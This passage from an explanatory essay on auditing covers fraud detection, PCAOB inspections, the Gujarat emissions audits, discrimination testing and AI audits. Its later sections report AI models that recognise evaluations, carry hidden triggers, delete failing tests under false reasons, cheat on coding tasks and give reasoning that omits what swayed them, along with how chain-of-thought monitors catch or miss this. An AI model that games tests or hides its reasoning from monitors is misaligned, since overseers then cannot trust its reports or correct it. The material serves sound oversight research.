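The first assumption is that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies. If they were less honest, the method overestimates the amount of hidden fraud elsewhere. But on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. There was also no statistically significant difference in the frauds exposed from 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded. The second assumption, that this attention exposed every fraud by Andersen's clients, is almost certainly false, since some frauds would escape any scrutiny, but that error makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low.

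The choice of measure matters more. The one-third figure comes from frauds that auditors exposed and from corrections to published accounts, where the extra scrutiny was probably most thorough. For shareholder lawsuits in general, and for cases the securities regulator pursued, the method gives an estimate of about half for the share that comes to light.

None of this gives a failure rate for auditors, because employees, journalists and regulators missed the hidden frauds too. Still, auditors exposed frauds at former Andersen clients at 3.4 times the rate at other companies. That figure is based on only 21 cases, but it suggests auditors can find much more when they have a strong reason to look.

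### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the PCAOB to give auditors such a reason. Each year it re-examines parts of selected audits and publishes the share with a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The latest results for the six largest firms came out in August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these rates by year of inspection.

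| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) cites an October staff report that described continued improvement across a broad range of firms. Audits of brokerage firms remain much worse. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent the year before.

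A company's accounts can be right even if the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit industry, points out that the 312 inspections at the six firms led to only one correction of published accounts. The inspections could have missed other errors, though, because inspectors see only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures. Without direct access to the company's books or managers, they often can't tell whether its accounts are right.

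The rates also can't be applied to all audits, because the PCAOB mostly inspects ones it considers risky. At Deloitte in 2025 it chose 48 audits for their risk, 12 at random and 4 to study particular topics. None of the 12 random ones had a serious deficiency, but a sample that small rules out only a rate above about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, asks in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) whether the Big Four's sudden improvement came from better audits or a laxer regulator. He estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the fall from 20 to 8 per cent was random. Under the Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The previous year's reports on the Big Four all had the same date, but the dates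 on the new ones span nine weeks. Kramer thinks firms may have persuaded the board to remove some findings its staff had proposed.

He admits that this is speculation, and there are other explanations. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's combined rate was also only 12 per cent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so 8 per cent is less surprising than it seems when compared only with the figures since 2022. The draft findings would show whether the board had removed any, but they are confidential by law. Kramer suggests that the firms' clients ask to see them, which clients are allowed to do.

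### Rewarding what is easy to audit

Since PCAOB inspectors work from an auditor's files, a firm can improve its results by doing better audits or by keeping better files. The British accounting scholar Michael Power described the general problem in the 1990s, when audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Good teaching is hard to audit, but an auditor can easily check whether a school has written targets and completed its forms, so schools produce them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable".

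Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work, and pay less attention to the work itself. Staff may then keep the paperwork separate from what they really do, so it tells the auditor little, as with the safety committee that kept excellent minutes. Or staff may let the paperwork dictate what they do, as when teachers neglect whatever the forms leave out. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of AI companies could become "a checkbox exercise".

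Power identifies a tendency but does not measure its strength. Some paperwork also improves the work. A surgical team that has to record how many sponges it used will count them, and a committee that has to write down its reasons may realise that it doesn't have any. Who hires the auditors may also affect what they check and how thoroughly.

### Changing who pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost closer to 40,000, so many auditors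 were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the system at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20 per cent of the readings without warning. In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

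At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but independent engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors reported that 73 per cent of the plants were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the engineers found 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

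The new system made such false readings 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' readings.

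The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, mostly because they released less into the water. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the difference in average pollution came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

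The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Auditors' reports of pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant under the new system, so this evidence is weaker than the rest. Duflo and colleagues also think that some of the changes would achieve little alone. For example, an auditor who fears spot checks still gains from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose whom to hire.

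The old system fits Power's description well. Auditors filed complete reports that had little to do with what the chimneys emitted, and the regulator hardly read them. But the experiment made the same kind of audit a fairly accurate measure of pollution by changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, which shows that audits don't have to be as empty as Power described. A company could apply the lesson by letting a regulator choose the auditor of its safety committee. It could also forbid managers to promise a delivery date before the committee votes, a rule that an auditor can check against the dates on contracts.

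The spot checks in Gujarat worked because engineers could return to the same chimney, typically ten days later, and repeat the measurement. But nobody can go back and measure how much a committee's review affected a launch. The closest substitute may be a planted test, an idea that Duflo and colleagues attribute to the economist David Rahman. In his theory, an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. With the board's permission, an auditor could send the safety committee a file on a fictitious pump, with a dangerous fault hidden in the test results. If the committee approved the pump, the auditor would have good reason to distrust the minutes of its other reviews. If it refused, she would know that its members read their files and are willing to say no. She would still not know whether the chief executive would accept the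 refusal of a pump he had promised to a hospital.

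## Inferring a decision rule by testing from outside

An auditor can learn a good deal about a decision rule through outside tests, even when the decider keeps no records and refuses interviews. For example, she can send a company a fictitious job application, or ask a chatbot the same question under two different names. She needs nobody's permission for these tests, whereas she would need the board's permission to put a fictitious pump before a safety committee.

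### Changing one feature

The basic method is the counterfactual test, in which the inspector changes one feature of a case and keeps the rest the same. If a bank refuses a loan to an applicant aged 61 but grants it to an otherwise identical applicant aged 59, age was one of the reasons for the refusal. If the bank refuses both, age may still matter for other applicants, so the inspector has to test many cases to learn much about the rule.

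Courts use a similar idea. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a US ruling that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have treated the employee the same way if only her race had been different. But people disagree about what to hold fixed. Suppose a bank looks only at income, and employers in a certain trade pay women less than men. If the inspector changes "female" to "male" on a woman's loan application, the bank's decision stays the same. Yet a man with the same career would have earned more and might have got the loan. *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) argues for a broader comparison that also changes whatever else would have differed with the applicant's sex. Testing the bank can show how it responds to changes on the form, but the broader comparison also requires an estimate of what the man would have earned, which has to come from elsewhere.

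### Fictitious applicants

An inspector can't run even the narrow test properly on a human recruiter, who would notice if the same CV arrived twice under different names. Researchers therefore send different CVs, assign the names at random and compare averages. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They aimed to apply for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and to send eight applications for each job. Half the applicants had distinctively Black names and half distinctively white ones.

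Within 30 days, employers contacted about 25 per cent of the white applicants and 23 per cent of the Black applicants. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or nearly 900 lost contacts. They detected no difference in contact rates between names within each racial group, which suggests that employers were reacting to race rather than the sound of a particular name.

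The gap varied greatly between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an inspector who looked only at the average would have concluded that sex made no difference.

Showing that some companies discriminate is much easier than identifying which ones do. With 1,000 applications to one company and a contact rate of 24 per cent, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 2.7 percentage points if the applications were independent, which is more than the average gap. Comparing applicants for the same job removes some of this noise, but a company with an average gap can still appear fair, and a fair company can still appear to discriminate. Kline and colleagues therefore chose a list of companies so that they expected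 no more than 5 per cent of those on it to be there by mistake. The list had 23 companies, which together accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the lost contacts.

The experiment shows a pattern of decisions at these companies but not who was responsible for it. Head office might have set a policy, or local managers might have acted on prejudices that they would sincerely deny. Gaps were much smaller where one central office seemed to decide whom to contact, and larger in industries where staff deal with customers. They varied little with the outside software that ran a company's hiring website, so automatic screening probably does not explain them. But Kline and colleagues say that their analysis cannot reveal the specific policies or practices behind the pattern. The experiment also covers only the first contact, so it would miss discrimination at the interview by a company that treated everyone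 alike at this stage.

### Questioning an algorithm

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on an earlier experiment of this kind that took months to set up. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019), he contrasts it with a study of a program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. Testing the program was like querying it about one patient after another, hundreds of thousands of times, and required no stealth.

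Mullainathan had already made the general argument with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). An auditor can give an algorithm the same case twice under the same conditions, because it can start afresh each time. This isn't possible with a recruiter, who remembers earlier applicants and gets tired. The same four researchers added in 2020 that people who build an algorithm have to be far more specific than human decision-makers usually are, for instance about what it should predict, and that an inspector can then examine each of these choices.

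Modern AI systems complicate testing from outside. Some chatbots store information about a user between conversations, so an inspector should open a new account for each test. Many also choose their words partly at random. If a model recommends one applicant 60 per cent of the time and the same applicant with a different name 55 per cent of the time, the inspector needs about 1,500 runs for each name to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would still take a small fraction of the time that Kline and colleagues needed.

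The health-care program also shows what the counterfactual test can miss. It did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. The researchers found the bias by comparing patients with the same score, among whom the Black patients were sicker. The developers had used the cost of a patient's care to measure illness, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who received extra help.

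In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that studies estimating the effect of race on a decision overlook bias in decisions that are formally blind to race. They propose looking instead at whether similarly qualified people are treated differently, whatever the decider intended. An inspector doing this needs information about people's actual qualifications, as the researchers in the health-care study needed medical records. To explain the bias as well as measure it, she also needs to know what the developers told the program to predict.

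### The charge of a double standard

People complain more about the opacity of algorithms than about that of judges and loan officers, which seems odd if algorithms are so easy to question. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard. People give reasons for their decisions, but the stocking and photograph experiments showed that these reasons often fail to describe the process that produced the decisions. Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to demands that it describe the system's inner workings, because nobody asks judges to explain their decisions by describing their neurons. A useful explanation of either kind of decision would name the considerations that mattered, in terms an ordinary person could use to challenge the decision.

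In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill accepts that people are opaque but argues that the comparison with AI fails because human opacity is fairly stable and uniform. We have long experience of other people and roughly know what strange things they will and won't do, whereas AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and might fail in ways nobody has seen before. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations.

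Hill's argument applies directly to testing. Someone who has interviewed a loan officer can reasonably expect her to be much the same next month, but someone who tested ChatGPT in early April 2025 would have known little about how it behaved at the end of that month, after OpenAI's sycophantic update. AI systems are easy to test, but the results can go out of date overnight. The ease of testing also weakens the charge of a double standard, because it can be reasonable to demand more evidence about a system when evidence is easier to get.

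### What queries can miss

Black-box access is not enough for every audit, however many queries the auditor makes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about untried cases without further assumptions. An auditor can therefore find faults by querying a system, but cannot establish from queries alone that it has none.

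Suppose a company's model follows a hidden rule that one input in a million triggers. An auditor who sends 100,000 random queries will hit the rule with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance she would need about three million queries. The rule might still matter a great deal, because a system that answers a billion queries a day would trigger it about a thousand times a day.

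This assumes that the auditor's queries resemble those of real users. If she writes her own, they may never trigger the rule. Somebody who planted the rule deliberately could also make its trigger far rarer than one in a million. For example, the trigger could be a particular string of ten letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so an auditor guessing at random would almost certainly never find the right one. A sensible auditor would instead concentrate on cases where a fault is likely or would do most harm, but then, like the auditor who searches selected e-mails, she can't quantify the risk of missing one.

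Casper and colleagues also warn that how auditors design their inputs biases the results, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. They conclude that rigorous audits need white-box access and information about how a company trained and deployed its system.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. Such access provides evidence about the system itself instead of the company's description of it, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This view is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, roughly combines the two positions and argues that access should match the scope of the audit and the behaviour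 it assesses.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the disagreement experimentally. They trained more than 3,000 small models to sort cases into two classes, then trained programs to audit them with different amounts of access, data and computing power. In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor's program was reasonably large, but seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

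In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes ran the model on a different case and reported that answer instead. An auditor who saw only the answers did no better than guessing, however many queries she made, because she could not recognise a false answer without knowing what the model would really have said. She scored 0.5 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs. Access to the models' internal activity raised the score to roughly 0.7 on average, and higher when she also had plenty of data.

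These models took only five inputs each, so the figures may not apply to large language models. But the difference between the tasks helps explain why the dispute has lasted. Scholars who study discrimination mostly want to measure averages, which outside queries do well. Those who study deception worry that a developer or a model will behave differently for the auditor, in which case more queries may only produce more misleading answers.

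### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in official tests than on the road. American regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knew. In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, reported the emissions of three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road as well.

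Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, which did little to close the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Regulators kept testing, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to detect the official test. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a laboratory test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because each one would have reproduced the conditions it was designed to detect.

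The road measurements proved that the cars emitted far too much and strongly suggested that they behaved differently when tested. The measurements could not show whether this was a mistake, a rogue engineer's trick or a decision by management, so investigators needed internal documents and testimony. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to a statement of facts. According to that statement, engineers realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that both met the new American limits and sold well. Some employees objected to the software, but a supervisor heard both sides, told them to go ahead and warned them, in effect, not to get caught. The statement also says that about 40 employees at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi later destroyed thousands of documents.

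A German court convicted four former managers and engineers in 2025, nearly ten years after the company's admission. Martin Winterkorn, who was chief executive until the scandal broke, has denied wrongdoing. A few months of road testing showed what the cars did, but a decade of legal work has only partly established who decided it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that recent AI models can often recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this as the main reason for letting outside evaluators see more than a model's outputs.

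### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography offers a remedy for one form of this problem, in which a company shows the auditor one model and uses another on its customers. Joshua Kroll and colleagues described it in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law-review article by computer scientists and lawyers. They argued that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account. The public may not understand the code, and can't tell whether the owner really ran it. Kroll and colleagues wanted people to be able to check that an organisation had fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, even if the rule had to stay secret.

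First, the organisation publishes a commitment, which is a number calculated from its rule. Nobody can work back from the number to the rule, and the organisation can't later find a different rule that fits the same number. The commitment therefore serves the same purpose as scores that managers write down before they choose a supplier. Second, the organisation provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule gives this result for this applicant without revealing anything else.

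A small example shows how both steps can work. It uses a kind of commitment that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991. A lender gives applicants 4 points for each income band and 1 point for each year at their current address, and wants to keep these two weights secret. It picks two random numbers, 2 and 3, to disguise them. All the sums use remainders after division by 23, and the lender publishes

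- for income: 2^4 × 3^2 = 144, which leaves a remainder of **6**
- for years at the address: 2^1 × 3^3 = 54, which leaves a remainder of **8**.

The first exponent in each line is the weight and the second is the disguise. A rival who sees the 6 learns nothing about the weight, because every possible weight has a disguise that gives 6. For example, a weight of 1 with a disguise of 1 gives 2 × 3 = 6.

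An applicant in income band 2 has lived at her address for one year, so her score is 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9. The lender tells her the score and also combines the disguises in the same way, which gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. She now does two calculations. From the published numbers and her own details she gets

6^2 × 8^1 = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12.

From the score and the combined disguise she gets

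2^9 × 3^7 = 1,119,744, which also leaves a remainder of 12.

The results agree because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The applicant's calculation with the published numbers therefore adds up the hidden weights as the lender should have done, which lets her check her score without seeing them.

With numbers this small, the lender could cheat. If it wanted to give her a score of 5, it could try every disguise until it found that 2 works, because 2^5 × 3^2 also equals 288. Real systems use numbers about 77 digits long, and no known method could finish this search on an ordinary computer in any useful time. The lender must also not know how to write one of the two base numbers as a power of the other.

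In this example, two applicants who compared their scores could usually work out the lender's two secret weights, even if the lender were honest. This leak comes from the scores rather than the proof, and the lender could reduce it by revealing only whether each applicant passed. Proving that a hidden score is above a threshold takes more complex mathematics, as does proving the many steps in an AI model that are not simple sums.

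These steps make proofs for large models slow to produce. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported zkLLM, a system that could prove a language model with 13 billion weights had processed an input correctly. Producing the proof took just under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and somebody else could check it in seconds. The same processor could run the model itself on such an input in less than a second, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long or more. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported a proof for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. If zkLLM's time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours per proof on one processor. Many processors could share the work, but it would still be impractical for a company to do this for every answer it gives.

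The company need not prove every answer. It could commit to a complete log of its answers, and the auditor could then pick some at random and demand proofs for those. As with the missing signatures on design changes, 59 valid proofs would make her 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the logged answers came from some other model. Generating those proofs for a model with 13 billion weights would take about 15 hours on one processor. A regulator that the company trusted with a copy of the model could use far less computation by checking that the copy matched the commitment and rerunning the 59 queries.

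Either method would catch the dishonest developer in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, because no valid proof would connect the false answer to the auditor's query. But neither would have caught Volkswagen. Its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, and that software included the rule for recognising a test. The company could therefore have committed to the software and truthfully proved that it produced the clean result in the laboratory and the dirty result on the road.

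A proof also does not show why the lender chose the rule. The applicant can be certain that the lender applied the rule it committed to, without knowing that the rule gives 4 points for each income band and 1 for each year at an address. Even if she knew these weights, she could not tell whether the lender had derived them from years of repayment records or picked them to keep out people from a certain part of town. If the lender's credit committee discussed its reasons, it must have done so by the date of the commitment. That date would help a court decide whose e-mails to ask for.

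## Reading the written reasoning of an AI system

If the lender had an AI model judge each application, a court might have more direct evidence to read than e-mails. Most leading models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer, and a company can save this text along with the decision. For a loan, the model might compare the applicant's income with her debts, consider a payment she missed in 2023 and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The way models learn to write such text gives some reasons to doubt that it is a complete record of the decision process.

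### How models learn to reason in writing

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of human writing, which includes many examples of people working through problems. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that such a model does better on hard questions if the user asks it to think step by step. On one set of arithmetic problems, this request raised a GPT-3 model's score from 18 to 79 per cent.

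Developers have since trained models to reason at length even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common two-stage method. The developer first trains the model to imitate long worked solutions. In the second stage, a form of reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The model might attempt each problem 16 times, and the program marks each final answer right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely.

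In the second stage the program grades only the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see this as an opportunity because the reasoning may contain things that the answer would leave out. Developers reward models for answers that look helpful and harmless, but the reasoning only has to lead to a good answer. Before cheating on a task, models have often written remarks like "Let's hack". But this training does not reward a model for accurately reporting why it chose an answer, and it also makes useless or misleading sentences more likely if they happen to appear in successful attempts.

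### Why hard problems leave traces

A better reason to expect real information in a chain of thought is that a model can do only so much without one. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each fragment of text through a fixed series of layers. Results can move from earlier layers to later ones, but not back. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each able to do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. After 100 steps, the model runs out of layers. To continue, it has to write down its result so far, so that it can read that text from the first layer when it produces the next fragment. It therefore needs at least ten passes, and has to write something between passes.

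The text a model writes can also carry only a little information at a time. If the model chooses each fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000, a fragment can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), and an inspector can see every fragment.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can normally understand what it writes. The claim about readability is an observation about current models, which learned from human language and tend to use words in their usual senses. The claim about working memory guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so a model could write out the harmless part of a task and do the harmful part in its activations.

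Many decisions don't need long reasoning. A model can probably judge a simple loan application in a single pass, so its decision need not depend on anything it writes. It may still write out its reasons because training has given it the habit. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity to do so, and regard monitoring that relies on propensity as less robust.

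### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reports the reasons that produced the answer. Safety researchers often aim for a less demanding property, monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect the behaviour she is interested in.

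Suppose a coding model is about to delete a test that its program keeps failing. It writes in its reasoning that the test is out of date, but it would delete any test its program failed. The reasoning is unfaithful because the stated reason is not the real one, but it is still monitorable because a reader can see the planned deletion and stop it. Reasoning can also be faithful but not monitorable, if a model records its real reasons in a shorthand that nobody else can follow.

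Monitorability may be all that the model's owner needs. It is less useful to someone whose loan application the model has rejected, because she already knows what it did and wants to know why.

### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a reason. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably an operative reason, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

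In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 13 kinds of reasoning problem, with hints added to the prompts. In some prompts, the user said which answer they thought was right. Others began with several solved examples whose correct answer was always (A). When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answers, and only one mentioned the hint.

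The models instead gave other arguments. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Normally the model explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football and called the sentence plausible. After a series of examples whose answer was always (A), which in this question meant "implausible", it wrote that the phrase was not common in football and probably belonged to another sport. This reason sounded relevant, as did those given by the shoppers who chose stockings by position.

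These models had not gone through the second stage of training described above. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment with two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, using six kinds of hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened anyway, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose that on questions with four options, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 to the other two combined. Chance then accounts for about 20 switches to each option, so the hint caused about 180 of the 200. If 45 chains of thought mention the hint, the score is 45/180, or 25 per cent.

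Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent for faithfulness on average and R1 scored 39 per cent. Both did better than the non-reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested, but most of their reasoning still left out something that had changed the answer. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised faithfulness at first, but it then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

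A reader of the reasoning would not necessarily miss three quarters of everything that matters, because a model can use a hint like "the answer is (C)" without any reasoning and so has no need to write about it. Korbak and colleagues object that such experiments don't separate a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from its need to do so, and mostly use simple questions and answers. Later in 2025 METR, the non-profit evaluator, tried hints that took some work to decode, and found that the reasoning almost always showed the model using them. A chain of thought is therefore weakest as evidence about influences that are simple and easy to act on, such as an applicant's name or sex.

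### Measuring current models

Developers now use broader tests. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes three types that Guan, Wang and colleagues developed at OpenAI. In the first, which resembles the hint experiment, researchers change something in the input and check whether a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect the effect by reading the model's reasoning. In the second, they give the model problems with known solution methods and check whether the monitor can tell which method the model followed. In the third, the monitor has to predict some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

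The monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and clears 80 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores zero. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they could see only its actions. Leading models at the time were generally monitorable, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Asking the model a follow-up question and giving the monitor the extra reasoning also helped. A developer can restore the model to the point at which it answered before asking the follow-up, which an interviewer can't do with a person.

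Even a monitor with a good score has the base-rate problem that makes polygraphs so bad at screening. If one task in 1,000 involves cheating, a monitor that scores 0.72 in this way will raise about 220 false alarms for every correct one. Unlike an employer screening for spies, a developer can sometimes cheaply run the model again and use the new result. Korbak and colleagues note that a high rate of false alarms may be tolerable in such cases.

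When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, The Stack reported. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the previous version, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). These monitorability results can't be compared directly with the percentages from the hint experiments.

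### A warning from 2025

Korbak and colleagues, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, had warned that this might happen. They argued that written reasoning gives developers a rare view into their models, and that developers could lose this view without intending to.

Written reasoning could become harder to read as developers use more reinforcement learning. The first stage of training keeps a model close to human language, but reinforcement learning rewards any text that leads to right answers, readable or not. A more direct danger is that developers start to grade the reasoning, perhaps to make it shorter or less offensive. The model may then learn to write reasoning that earns good grades but reflects its decisions less accurately. Grading the answers can have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. Developers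 could also adopt designs that do more of the reasoning in activations and less in words.

They wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They did not ask developers to preserve readable reasoning in all circumstances, because grading it might make models safer in other ways, and a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), these requests have partly become obligations in Europe for companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice, which must file the evaluation with the EU's AI Office.

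The group made no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but a company that expected embarrassment or lawsuits would be tempted to train the system to produce reasoning that looks safe. A company that let an auditor read the raw text in confidence would feel less of this temptation than one that published it.

Developers can also grade reasoning by accident. OpenAI found that it had done so while training some models, investigated, and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly accepted this conclusion and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

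Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use a standard measure called mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output before reading − uncertainty after reading.

For example, a reader who thinks a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe response has one bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning always leaves her 90 per cent sure which it will be, 0.47 bits remain, so she has gained 0.53 bits of information. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had made harder to monitor. In principle, though, a chain of thought could remove all uncertainty about the output just by stating it, without giving any reason for it. Bakker and Anwar found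 that their training made the final answer depend more on the reasoning, which is some evidence that the training does more than encourage models to state their output in advance.

### Solving problems without writing

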